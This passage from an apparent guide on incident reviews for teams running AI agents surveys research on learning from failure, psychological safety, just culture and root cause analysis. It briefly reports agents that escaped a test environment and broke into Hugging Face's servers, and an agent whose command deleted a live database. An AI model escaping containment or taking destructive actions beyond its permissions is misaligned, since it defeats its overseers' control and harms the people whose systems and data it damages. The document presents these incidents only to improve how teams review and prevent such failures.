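Experiments can show what people do within an hour or a few weeks, but researchers have to use historical records to see whether organisations improve over years.

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) used data on orbital launches around the world to estimate how the chance of a failed launch changed with the number of successes and failures an organisation had already had. Experience of failure was associated with a larger improvement than experience of success, and its benefit faded more slowly. These results seem to contradict the experiments by Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, possibly because a lost rocket usually leads to an investigation, a redesign and a lot of spending, whereas the players in the game got a message on a screen.

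Individual surgeons showed a different pattern. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) analysed ten years of data on 71 heart surgeons who were using a new technique, covering more than 6,500 procedures. Surgeons' later results improved more with their own past successes than with their own failures, but more with colleagues' failures than with colleagues' successes. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to blame their own failures on circumstances, which leaves them with little to correct. The difference between one's own failures and other people's also matches the results of the symbol game.

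*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) is the study closest to Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. It used US data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger.

None of these studies assigned failures at random, so each result has other possible explanations. A launch organisation that has just had several failures may have been unlucky, and would then tend to do better next time without learning anything. Programmes that kept failing may have closed, leaving in the data those that learned more from failure. A surgeon with many past successes may be a better surgeon, or may get different patients after a death. The airline researchers compared each airline with itself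 over time, which removes fixed differences between airlines but not the effects of changes such as new aircraft or a new manager who encourages staff to report incidents.

The studies also count failures, not debriefs, so they can't show how much of an improvement came from people discussing an event and how much from engineers replacing a faulty part. The airline result is still a useful warning for a team running agents, because even an industry that investigates accidents thoroughly seems to have learned little from near misses that didn't look frightening.

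### Choosing which events to review

A team should choose which events to review by what could plausibly have happened, not only by the actual damage. An agent that deletes a test database because it confused two names deserves much the same discussion as one that deletes the live database for the same reason, and the team can learn from the first with less damage done. If a careless approval causes harm one time in 50, a team that waits for harm will let an average of 49 careless approvals pass before its first review.

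A near-miss report should include one sentence about what would have happened if the lucky detail had been different. Grigorev's deletion would have been a near miss if Amazon had refused the destroy command for some unrelated reason, but he would have learned nothing from a report that contained only "command failed". The sentence has to be realistic, because people will soon ignore reports that describe every typing error as a potential catastrophe.

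The team should also review a few successful runs, chosen at random so that people don't just pick their favorites. The procedure section below covers how to sample these runs and the near misses. Following the 2006 experiment, reviews of successes should look for mistakes that happened not to matter, and reviews of failures should include what the agent and the people did well. The evidence for this division is thin, but trying it takes little extra work.

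Successful runs are also useful for comparison with failures. Ellis, Carette and colleagues suggest that people compare their actions with similar actions in more or less successful situations, and this is unusually easy to do with agents. For example, a very long conversation in all ten failed runs is weak evidence that length caused the failures if 95% of the successful runs were just as long.

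The best comparison is between a failed run and a successful run of the same task, with the same model, instructions and tools. The reviewer compares the transcripts to find the first difference that could matter, such as only one agent listing the affected resources before a deletion.

Comparing one successful run with one failed run can easily mislead, because agents vary from run to run. If an agent takes an optional step in 60% of its runs, whether or not they succeed, the chance that the step appears in the successful run but not the failed one is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. With 20 such steps, the reviewer should expect about five differences that look like explanations but are due to chance. Luck is a much less likely explanation if a step appears in all of five successful runs and none of five failed ones, because the chance of that pattern is about 0.08% for any one such step. The team can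 then test the suspected step with the replay procedure from *ReplayRCA*.

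## Psychological safety: surveys, field studies and reporting schemes

Many near misses leave no obvious trace. If an engineer approves a dangerous command without reading it and no harm results, the engineer may be the only person who knows. The team can debrief that event only if the engineer mentions it, which depends partly on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that people can admit an error or raise a concern without punishment or humiliation. Studies fairly consistently link psychological safety to reporting and learning, but the evidence that raising it improves performance is much weaker.

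### What the survey asks

The usual survey of psychological safety comes from *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999). Team members use a seven-point scale to rate the accuracy of seven statements, including that the team often holds mistakes against people, that members can bring up problems and tough issues, and that it is difficult to ask teammates for help. Researchers reverse the scores for the negative statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average the answers.

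A team that supervises agents could add its own statement to the survey, such as "If I stop a run that turns out to be harmless, people here will hold it against me." Small teams should be careful with the results, because a manager of four people can often guess who gave the lowest score.

The survey records what people believe about their team, which may differ from what they do. All 217 studies in the *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* relied on self-report, and none observed behaviour.

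### Hospital units that reported more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

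The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, and they found more in the units that staff rated better. Detected errors had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached staff and 0.76 with how well staff thought the unit performed. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The severity of patients' illness didn't explain the pattern, which became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for it.

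Her explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal their errors. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors per thousand patient days and staff reveal 90% of them, while another makes 30 and staff reveal 10%. The first unit's records show 18 errors and the second's show 3, so the worse unit looks six times safer.

Comparing errors by how investigators found them supports this explanation. The correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also turned up in the charts, where staff had less control over what investigators saw. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit.

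However, the study covered only eight units, so a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.95. A direct survey measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with detected errors, which was not statistically significant. The study also can't show whether the open units actually made fewer errors, as Edmondson acknowledges.

The units differed even within the same hospital. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Edmondson told the magazine that these climates are specific to small work groups and depend heavily on particular doctors and nurse managers. A company-wide policy on honest reporting may therefore have little effect on an engineer whose own manager gets angry about mistakes.

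A company that rewards teams for having few agent incidents may likewise be rewarding them for not reporting incidents. But it has an advantage over the hospitals, because it can check reports against its logs instead of patients' charts. If the logs contain 40 blocked deletions in a month and staff reported 6 of them, the reporting rate is 15%. If reports and that percentage both rise, that is probably good news.

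### Safety, learning and performance

Edmondson's 1999 study covered 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in how much they reported learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors. It accounted for 35% when managers outside the team rated that behaviour. The second figure is more convincing because people who are happy with their team may rate it highly on everything.

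Interviews illustrated what the scores could mean. Members of a team that stained furniture used to respond to criticism by looking for fault in the critic, but later they thanked people who pointed out drips. The surveys covered one company at one time, so they can't show whether feeling safe helped teams learn or learning well helped them feel safe.

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The table gives the paper's average correlations, corrected for imprecise measurement.

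| Outcome | Correlation with psychological safety, individuals | Correlation, groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The correlation with individual performance was 0.40 when people judged the performance and 0.07 when the measure was objective, such as a course mark. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half of 1% of the variation. The correlation with individual performance was also higher in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19), which suggests that journals have favoured stronger results.

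For groups, the correlation did not differ significantly between subjective and objective measures, which makes the average of 0.29 harder to dismiss. But only 13% of all the correlations came from studies in which different people supplied the two measures being correlated. The link may also be indirect. In *How Psychological Safety Affects Team Performance*, Kim, Lee and Connerton (2020) studied 104 Korean sales and service teams and found no direct effect of safety on effectiveness. Safety was linked to effectiveness through learning behaviour and the team's confidence in its abilities, so a team that feels safe but never reviews its work may gain little.

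Some researchers think a team can have too much psychological safety. *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) reports five studies in which very high levels were associated with worse performance on routine tasks, although holding the team collectively accountable reduced the harm. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Cappelli gave the example of a nurse, who should follow the standard protocol for giving medicine rather than try something different. Critics reply that the declines in performance were very small, rested on sparse data, and came partly from work that isn't really routine, such as nursing.

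Even if the finding is right, it is mainly a warning about people who feel free to improvise. An engineer can work under strict rules for approving deletions and still feel safe admitting they broke one.

### Psychological safety inside debriefs

Sommer, Marung and colleagues (2026), in *Debriefing in practice*, surveyed 177 German paramedics about the debriefs they hold after real emergencies. Among the 116 trainees, psychological safety correlated at 0.61 with how highly they rated their debriefs. Part of this correlation comes from the questionnaire itself, because the debriefing scale included questions about the learning atmosphere. The survey didn't measure how well anyone treated patients afterwards.

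*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) describes a study by Dufresne of anaesthesia teams who debriefed after a simulated emergency. Teams felt less safe when the leader made negative judgments. They also felt less safe when the leader balanced advocacy and inquiry in the first ten minutes, although Rudolph and colleagues recommend this technique for discussing errors without humiliating anyone. The technique itself may not be at fault, since leaders may have used it earlier with teams that were already tense. Even so, spending the first ten minutes on the order of events and leaving the facilitator's concerns for later is an easy precaution.

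There is plenty of advice on how to begin a debriefing, but most of it is untested. In *Team debriefings in healthcare*, Kolbe, Schmutz and colleagues (2021) draw on the literature and their own experience to recommend explicit ground rules, a commitment to confidentiality and openness about what each party wants from the session. They also warn facilitators not to press distressed people for details, since this may cause harm. After a serious agent failure, the engineer who was on duty may need a few days, or a private conversation, before helping to reconstruct the event.

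### Experiments that tried to raise it

If psychological safety improves performance, an experiment that raises safety should raise performance too. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a randomised trial with about 1,000 teams at a global healthcare company. For six weeks, some managers received emails and a one-page guide encouraging weekly one-to-one meetings about each employee's needs and aspirations. Others received similar encouragement to discuss obstacles to people's work, and a control group received neither.

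Meetings about individual needs raised the team's psychological safety by 1.82 points, or 2.2%. The increase from meetings about work obstacles was smaller and not significant. The intervention was only a few emails, which managers were free to ignore, so a small effect is still encouraging. However, employees felt no more able to speak their minds in the company as a whole. The 2025 version of *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* adds that employees also came to see their teams as more innovative and their managers as better leaders, though these perceptions don't show that anyone worked better.

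Other experiments leave the same gap. The intervention tested in the trial *Group-Based Psychological Safety Intervention to Prevent Workplace Bullying* raised psychological safety by about 0.2 standard deviations, but it targeted bullying and engagement. In the controlled study *Virtual Reality Air‐to‐Ground Handoff Education*, emergency nurses' psychological safety scores rose by 25%, but the course also taught them how to hand over patients, so any improvement in their work could have come from that training.

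O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in healthcare. Results were mixed, and few of the studies used objective measures. In one that did, near misses and serious events requiring investigation fell markedly after a training course. The fall in near misses is hard to interpret because, as Edmondson's hospital study shows, staff may have had fewer of them or reported fewer of them.

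None of these experiments raised psychological safety and then isolated its effect on an objective measure of performance. The case for it in debriefs rests on correlations and on the reasonable argument that a team can't discuss mistakes that nobody admits. A company with many agent teams could run a better test by randomly choosing some teams to receive a written guarantee about honest reports, then comparing how many of the logged near misses each group reports.

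### How confidential reporting works in aviation

Pilots have long had this kind of guarantee. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts read it and may phone with questions. They then return the strip as proof of reporting, remove identifying details, and add the account to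 a public database. If they spot an urgent hazard, they alert the people who can fix it.

In return, the FAA promises not to use the report against the person who sent it. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, the person sent the report within ten days, and they had no violations in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and it doesn't stop an airline from disciplining its employee.

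These limits make the promise credible because pilots know in advance what it covers. The scheme has no comparison group, so nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports can't show how common a problem is either.

Companies that run agents could copy the practice of sending reports to someone who cannot punish staff. Confidentiality is harder to copy, because everyone in a team of five knows who was on call when the failure happened, and the logs often show who approved a command. A clear promise about consequences will usually protect the people involved better than removing their names.

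### "Just culture" and "blameless" reviews

Aviation and healthcare organisations often promise a "just culture", which protects people who make honest mistakes but allows discipline for reckless behaviour. A common version sorts behaviour into three categories.

| Behaviour | Example with an agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An engineer confuses two similar database names | Support the engineer and change the names |
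| Risky habit | An engineer approves commands unread, as the whole team does | Coach the team and remove the reason for the habit |
| Recklessness | An engineer turns off a permission check, knowing the danger, to finish early | Consider discipline |

Software firms more often promise a "blameless" postmortem, which John Allspaw popularised at the online marketplace Etsy. Reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly given what they knew, and they look for changes to the system instead of someone to punish. This promise concerns the review, whereas a just culture is a promise about how the organisation will treat people, which can include punishment.

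One objection to blamelessness is that it removes accountability. If an engineer ignores the same warning five times, colleagues who follow the rules will resent a process that treats each one as a fault in the system. A customer who has lost data may also want to know that somebody is responsible.

But a just culture has a problem too, because somebody has to decide which behaviour was reckless. Outcome bias can make that person judge the same behaviour more harshly when the damage was serious. An engineer who can't predict the decision has a reason to stay silent. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who makes this decision matters more than where they draw the line.

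A better reply to the objection is to separate learning reviews from disciplinary inquiries. International aviation rules make preventing future accidents the sole purpose of an accident investigation and require any proceedings to assign blame to be separate. A company can do the same by putting different people in charge of each process. Both can use the logs, which don't depend on what anyone admits, but only the learning review should use what people said in the debrief.

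The debrief holds people accountable for describing what happened honestly and carrying out the fixes they agreed to, while a disciplinary inquiry handles the rare case of suspected recklessness or malice. Managers should decide whether a case needs an inquiry before the debrief starts. If they open an inquiry because of what someone admitted in a debrief, people won't trust the next debrief.

The separation is never perfect. A manager who hears someone admit a mistake can't forget it when deciding on promotions, which is a good reason to keep that manager out of the debriefing. Courts and regulators may also be able to demand the notes, so the facilitator shouldn't promise more confidentiality than the company can provide.

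### The people who oversee an agent

The engineer who approved a permission is easy to blame because the approval record shows their name and the time. It usually doesn't show that a narrower permission would have taken two days to set up, or that a manager wanted the agent running by Friday. Reviewers should ask what other options the engineer had and how colleagues handled similar requests. Grigorev could publish a frank account of approving the command that deleted his database partly because he was running his own platform, whereas an employee who did the same would be taking a bigger risk.

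An on-call worker may have let a suspicious run continue because they feared complaints about a false alarm. If one suspicious run in 50 would cause harm, a worker who stops them all will stop 49 harmless runs for every harmful one, and everyone whose work is delayed will notice. If those people complain, the worker will learn to wait. A debrief should therefore cover what happened the last time someone stopped a run unnecessarily. Managers can help by thanking people for reasonable false alarms in front of the colleagues who lost time.

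A customer's promise not to blame anyone doesn't bind the vendor that supplied the agent, so the vendor's staff may still worry about a contract penalty or need a lawyer's permission to speak. They may also be junior to everyone else in the meeting. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, lower-ranking cancer-care staff found it harder to decide whether to speak up about hypothetical errors and felt more uncomfortable doing so. Before any incident, the two companies should agree which records they will share. They should discuss compensation in a separate meeting from the debrief.

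### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to keep an incident inquiry separate from discipline. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. In October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

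The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which ABC News carried. OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of the violations.

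The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports the researchers' warning that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on employees.

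These public statements don't settle who is right. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality rules, and people can break such rules while doing valuable safety work. Nobody has published a measurement of the chilling effect that the researchers said they feared, but it could occur even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Colleagues who can't see which rule the three broke may conclude that it is safest to tell outside investigators as little as possible.

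Other companies can reduce this risk by setting the rules before an investigation starts. Staff should have a written list of what they may share with the outside investigator and a named person who can answer questions about borderline material the same day. If a company later dismisses someone for breaking those rules, it should explain the breach as specifically as the law and confidentiality allow.

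### Why blaming the model ends an inquiry early

A promise not to blame people can make it easy to blame the model instead. "The model hallucinated" embarrasses nobody in the room, so everyone may accept it and end the review there. That explanation is often true, just as "the pilot made an error" is often true, but it explains little about why the mistake caused harm and gives the team nothing to change except the model. If Grigorev had blamed only the agent's choice of command, he would have left its permissions and his untested backups unchanged.

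Sometimes the model is the main problem, and its developer needs to know. The team can check by running the same task with another model in a safe copy of the system, with the same instructions, tools and permissions. If one model attempts the deletion in 20 of 100 runs and the other in 1 of 100, switching models will help a lot. If the counts are 20 and 18, the cause is probably something the two setups share. Either way, the team still has to ask why a single bad command could reach live data.

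## Studies of routine incident reviews in hospitals and software firms

Researchers designed most of the debriefs described so far and measured what people did afterwards. Hospitals and software firms review incidents as part of their ordinary work, usually against a deadline, and seldom measure what changes afterwards. Studies have found that hospital reviews mostly recommend training, reminders and revised policies, and that hospitals carry out only some of these recommendations, so a review can identify the right causes without making later patients safer.

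### Root cause analysis and its critics

After a serious incident, most US hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, a structured investigation into how and why it happened. The term covers a range of techniques that healthcare borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In 1997, the main US accreditor of hospitals made these analyses compulsory for the most serious incidents. According to *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025), many hospitals then came to treat them as a formality required for accreditation.

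*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes the process at a 750-bed US teaching hospital. Someone from the quality office led a team of six to eight people, including senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved. The team met once or twice, interviewed the staff who had been present, and settled the wording of its report by email and phone. The staff involved mainly supply information and other people work out the lessons, so this isn't quite a debrief, and the average effects from debriefing research don't necessarily apply to it.

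Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, think the method is promising but has consistently delivered less than it should. Their first criticism is that the name encourages people to look for a single cause. Some of the techniques make this worse, such as the "five whys", in which the team asks why the incident happened, then why that happened, and so on about five times. Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, notes that it is one of the most widely taught techniques in healthcare, but not because of evidence that it works.

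Grigorev's deleted database shows the difficulty. Asking repeatedly why it was deleted leads from the destroy command to the old state file, then to the computer where he had left it, and finally to the setup mistake that Fortune identified. Asking why the data were gone for a day leads to automatic backups that the same command could delete and a restore procedure that he had never fully tested. Both answers are correct, and a team that pursues only one will leave the other problem in place.

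Peerally and colleagues also point out that hospitals usually give these investigations to local staff, who may lack training in the work and have to keep getting along with the people they investigate. They may stop at a cause that suits everyone, or leave out causes that the hospital can't afford to fix. Some causes are outside the hospital's control, such as the design of a supplier's equipment. Similarly, a company that rents its agent's model may find causes in the model that it can't fix itself.

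The paper describes a real case in which a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a cataract operation. The investigators found that an assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the room, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, ran training, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later another of its patients received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. Although the investigators had noticed the second lens in the first case, none of the hospital's changes would have kept an extra lens out of the room.

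### How strong the recommended actions are

Researchers have graded about 2,900 hospital recommendations using versions of a ranking from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Strong actions change equipment or a process so that safety depends less on what people remember to do. Weak actions depend almost entirely on people behaving differently, and medium actions fall in between. The hospital examples in the table come from *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020), a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, and the agent examples are analogies.

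| Grade | Hospital examples | Comparable action for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Interlocks, fewer steps, standardised equipment | Remove the agent's permission to delete live systems |
| Medium | Checklists, software changes, backup systems | Show the engineer a list of everything a command will delete |
| Weak | Double checks, warnings, new policies, training | Remind engineers to read commands before approving them |

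Grigorev's own changes ranged from strong to weak. Removing the agent's permission to execute commands was strong, testing his backups nightly was roughly medium, and reading every Terraform plan himself counts as weak because it is a double check.

A new line in an agent's system prompt is harder to grade. It resembles a warning because the agent may not follow it. But the agent receives it on every run, and the team can measure how often it fails, which is rarely possible with a warning poster.

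Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded all the root cause analyses of the most serious incidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, over several years. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, sampled investigations from three Australian states, including Victoria. The table shows their results alongside those from Hong Kong.

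| Study | Reviews | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues, Victoria, 2010–2015 | 227 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Kwok and colleagues, Hong Kong, 2016–2018 | 214 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Bowditch and colleagues, three Australian states, 2022–2023 | 300 | 6% | 51% | 43% |

The percentages in the last row are shares of 1,314 gradings, because some of the 1,006 recommendations received more than one grading. In Victoria, 72% of the reviews made no strong recommendation. Training and education made up 61% of the recommendations in Hong Kong, where the hospital authority had last run a central course in root cause analysis in 2009.

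Kellogg and colleagues found similar results when they sorted recommendations by type instead of grading them. Only 106 of the 302 reviews at their hospital proposed any change. The most common proposals were training (20%), changes to a process (20%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15%). After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team judged the sponge-counting policy sound, attributed the event partly to human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at two meetings.

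Weak actions often follow from how reviewers describe the cause. If they conclude that a nurse forgot a step, a reminder seems the obvious remedy. In Hong Kong, 30% of the recorded causes were failures to follow a policy or guideline. Many reports described these as "violations", which implies a deliberate choice, even when the person had forgotten a step or misread the situation. Bowditch and colleagues found that 47% of the causes in the Australian reports concerned human factors, such as staff decisions or communication within a team, and that 32 of the 300 reports gave no other kind of cause. Yet in almost every report, the reviewers stated that they had looked at the whole system.

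The grades are predictions based on the type of action, not measurements of its results. They follow a long-standing rule in safety engineering: remove a hazard if possible, otherwise guard against it, and only then rely on warnings. The rule is sensible, but a badly designed interlock can create new dangers, and Peerally and colleagues list the ranking among the ideas that healthcare still needs to evaluate. Training isn't always weak, either. Repeated simulation training received a medium grade in the Hong Kong study, though the training that these reviews recommend is often just a talk at a staff meeting.

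### Completion and recurrence

Hospitals carry out between 45% and 70% of their reviewers' recommendations, according to estimates cited by Peerally and colleagues. The reviews in Victoria made about five recommendations each, and 8% of these were strong, or 0.4 per review. If hospitals completed strong actions as often as the rest, they would complete one for every four to six reviews. The true rate may be lower, since strong actions such as redesigning equipment cost more than weak ones such as sending a memo.

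It is much harder to find out whether reviews stop incidents from recurring. Martin-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies in *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* and found only two that showed, to some extent, that root cause analysis had made patients safer. They concluded that the method is useful for finding causes but not for putting effective prevention in place.

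A later review, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023), found no study with comprehensive data on recurrence. Only one study in the review, by Kellogg and colleagues, reported repeated incidents. Their hospital kept finding objects left inside patients throughout the eight years, despite analysing each case. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and nobody knows how many objects surgeons would have left behind without the reviews, so the repeated incidents don't show that the reviews had no effect.

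Lea and colleagues also describe a study in which local managers rated 277 completed actions. The managers judged that 84% had made things better or much better and that none had made things worse. These ratings are weak evidence because the managers were judging changes in their own hospitals.

The evidence is too poor to show whether routine reviews prevent harm. No one seems to have run the most useful study, which would compare how often incidents recur after strong and weak corrective actions in similar hospitals. A firm with many agent teams could run a similar study quite cheaply by replaying the original task after each kind of fix and counting how often the failure returns.

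### The software postmortem

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's 2016 book on reliability, recommends blameless reviews and advises teams to decide in advance which incidents need a review.

Google's guidance gives more attention to follow-up after the discussion than many hospital reviews do. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) advises that an incident with several contributing causes needs a plan that tackles it from several directions. In a later workbook chapter, also called "Postmortem Culture", Google criticises a sample postmortem because most of its actions would limit the damage from a repeat failure but not prevent one. A team reviewing an agent's deletion of data could make the same mistake by recommending only faster backups.

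A Google engineer's slides for an SRE MUC Meetup (2023) include a sample plan to test each new release automatically before it reaches every machine and to add an item to the rollout checklist. By the hospital ranking, the automatic test would be a strong action if it blocked a faulty release, while the checklist item would be a medium one. The template also has a place to record where the team got lucky, which could help a team notice near misses.

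In the slides, a postmortem is complete only when the team has closed every action. Medrano Llama (2022) presents an older sample postmortem, for an invented 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search engine, with the status "Complete, action items in progress". The newer rule is better because under the older one, a team could count an incident as finished while the fault that caused it was still there.

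Medrano Llama also says postmortems can be used to calculate average times across many outages, such as the average time taken to detect a problem. Teams often track average repair time too, but it can mislead them. If 19 of a team's 20 outages in a quarter last 30 minutes and the other lasts 20 hours, the average is 88.5 minutes. If every outage in the next quarter lasts 30 minutes, the average drops to 30 minutes, although the team may have learned nothing.

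The average outage length can also rise when reliability improves. If the team prevents 10 of the 19 short outages, total downtime falls from 29.5 hours to 24.5, but the average rises to 147 minutes. A manager who sees only the average might cancel the work that prevented half the outages. For agents, it is more informative to count how often a particular failure occurs per thousand runs and to examine the longest incidents individually.

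### Interviews before action lists

Some software engineers think people rush to the action list in postmortems. John Allspaw is a leading figure in this group, which calls its approach "learning from incidents". Its best-known manual is the Howie guide, short for "how we got here". An investigator following the guide interviews people before the review meeting to find out what each of them saw, what they were trying to do and why it seemed reasonable. Participants try to understand the event before anyone proposes a fix.

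Vanessa Huerta Granda, a co-author of the guide, summarises the idea in the abstract of a 2026 QCon San Francisco talk, *It's Never the Thing That Broke*. She argues that failures in complex systems usually come from many things going right, changing and interacting unexpectedly, so people should look beyond the part that broke. Peerally and colleagues make a similar complaint about root causes. Bowditch and colleagues warn that investigators who rely on interviews and documents can miss how people normally work, and recommend observation and simulation as well.

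After an agent failure, an interviewer might ask the engineer how approvals usually go on a busy afternoon. If the engineer says that everyone approves the first ten requests without reading them, the team has learned of a habit that the transcript of one run could not show.

A team using this approach may understand an incident very well and still change nothing. Supporters can reply that engineers who understand their system will handle the next surprise better, even if it looks nothing like the last one, and the debriefing experiments give that reply some support. But the agent itself won't improve until somebody changes its instructions or permissions. A team that supervises agents should therefore adopt the interviews from this approach but still require a list of actions at the end.

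### Why a good discussion can change nothing

For *Investigating the investigations* (2026), Brunton and Lawn interviewed 15 senior leaders who commission or oversee these investigations in Australian public healthcare. The sample is small, and some participants recruited others, but their complaints help explain the figures above.

Several participants had seen the same recommendations repeated after different incidents. One had read all of their organisation's recommendations and didn't know what half of them meant. Another said, "No one checks later whether the recommendations actually made a difference." A third doubted that the lessons reached the staff who most needed them. Legal protection for the investigations helped staff speak openly, but it added to the problem because hospitals could often publish only the recommendations, without the account of what happened that would have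 explained them.

Time pressure also played a part. One leader had 28 days to finish each investigation, and another had once spent two weeks just assembling the team. Under such deadlines, training is attractive because investigators can recommend it without asking anyone for money or engineering time.

Investigations serve purposes besides prevention. One leader said that having done something gives the organisation a level of protection. Families, boards and regulators reasonably want to see that a hospital has taken a death seriously, but a thick report can satisfy them even if no one acts on it. Peerally and colleagues call this the "tombstone effect" because the report becomes a memorial to the incident.

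Someone also has to be responsible for organising the reviews. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* describes a hospital that tried to have clinical teams review their own patients' bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. This failed, mainly because front-line staff didn't see the reviews as their job. The reviews happened only after the infection control team took over organising them, with the clinicians attending and explaining the case.

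Healthcare has tried to fix some of these problems. Behrhorst and colleagues describe a 2015 reform called RCA2 (the second A stands for "action"), in which smaller, more independent teams review incidents selected by risk and push for stronger actions. Their example of a strong action is a flag in the electronic record that automatically alerts clinicians to certain test results, and their example of a weak one is an updated policy on communicating those results. They also mention "SWARMing", a short blame-free meeting held as soon as possible after an event. One study found that it increased incident reporting by 52%, which probably reflects greater openness but doesn't show that patients were safer.

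Software teams can easily prevent several of these failures. The action "Engineers should take more care with destructive commands" has no owner and no test. A team could instead write "The platform lead removes the agent's delete permission by Friday, and a colleague then tries a deletion in a copy of the system." Removing the permission also makes it much less important that anyone reads the report. Teams would catch many of the actions they forget if they opened each review by checking the fixes from the last one, as the US and Canadian armies do.

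### When the system changes before the review ends

Huerta Granda argues that AI makes incident reviews harder, because developers update models while teams change prompts and give agents new tools and permissions. By the time people have investigated an incident and acted on it, the system may have changed.

As a rough illustration, suppose some part of an agent system changes every two weeks on average, at random times. The chance that nothing has changed is about 87% after two days and about 4% after 45 days, the limit that Peerally and colleagues give for US hospital investigations. A team that wants to replay a failure should therefore save the transcript, exact model version, prompt and tool settings on the first day, even if the full review takes weeks.

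The argument is strongest for findings about a particular model. A team may discover that one version tends to use the most drastic command available, but the next version may not do so, or may fail in a new way. Many findings last longer than that. Grigorev's untested backups would have been dangerous with any model, and a delay on deletions, like the one Railway introduced, protects customers whichever agent sends the command. When a system changes quickly, teams therefore have another reason to prefer strong actions, and to turn what they learned about the model into a test that runs whenever the model changes.

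Software teams have less excuse than hospitals to settle for a reminder instead of a fix, because an engineer can often narrow an agent's permissions in an afternoon, while a hospital may need months to replace a confusing device.

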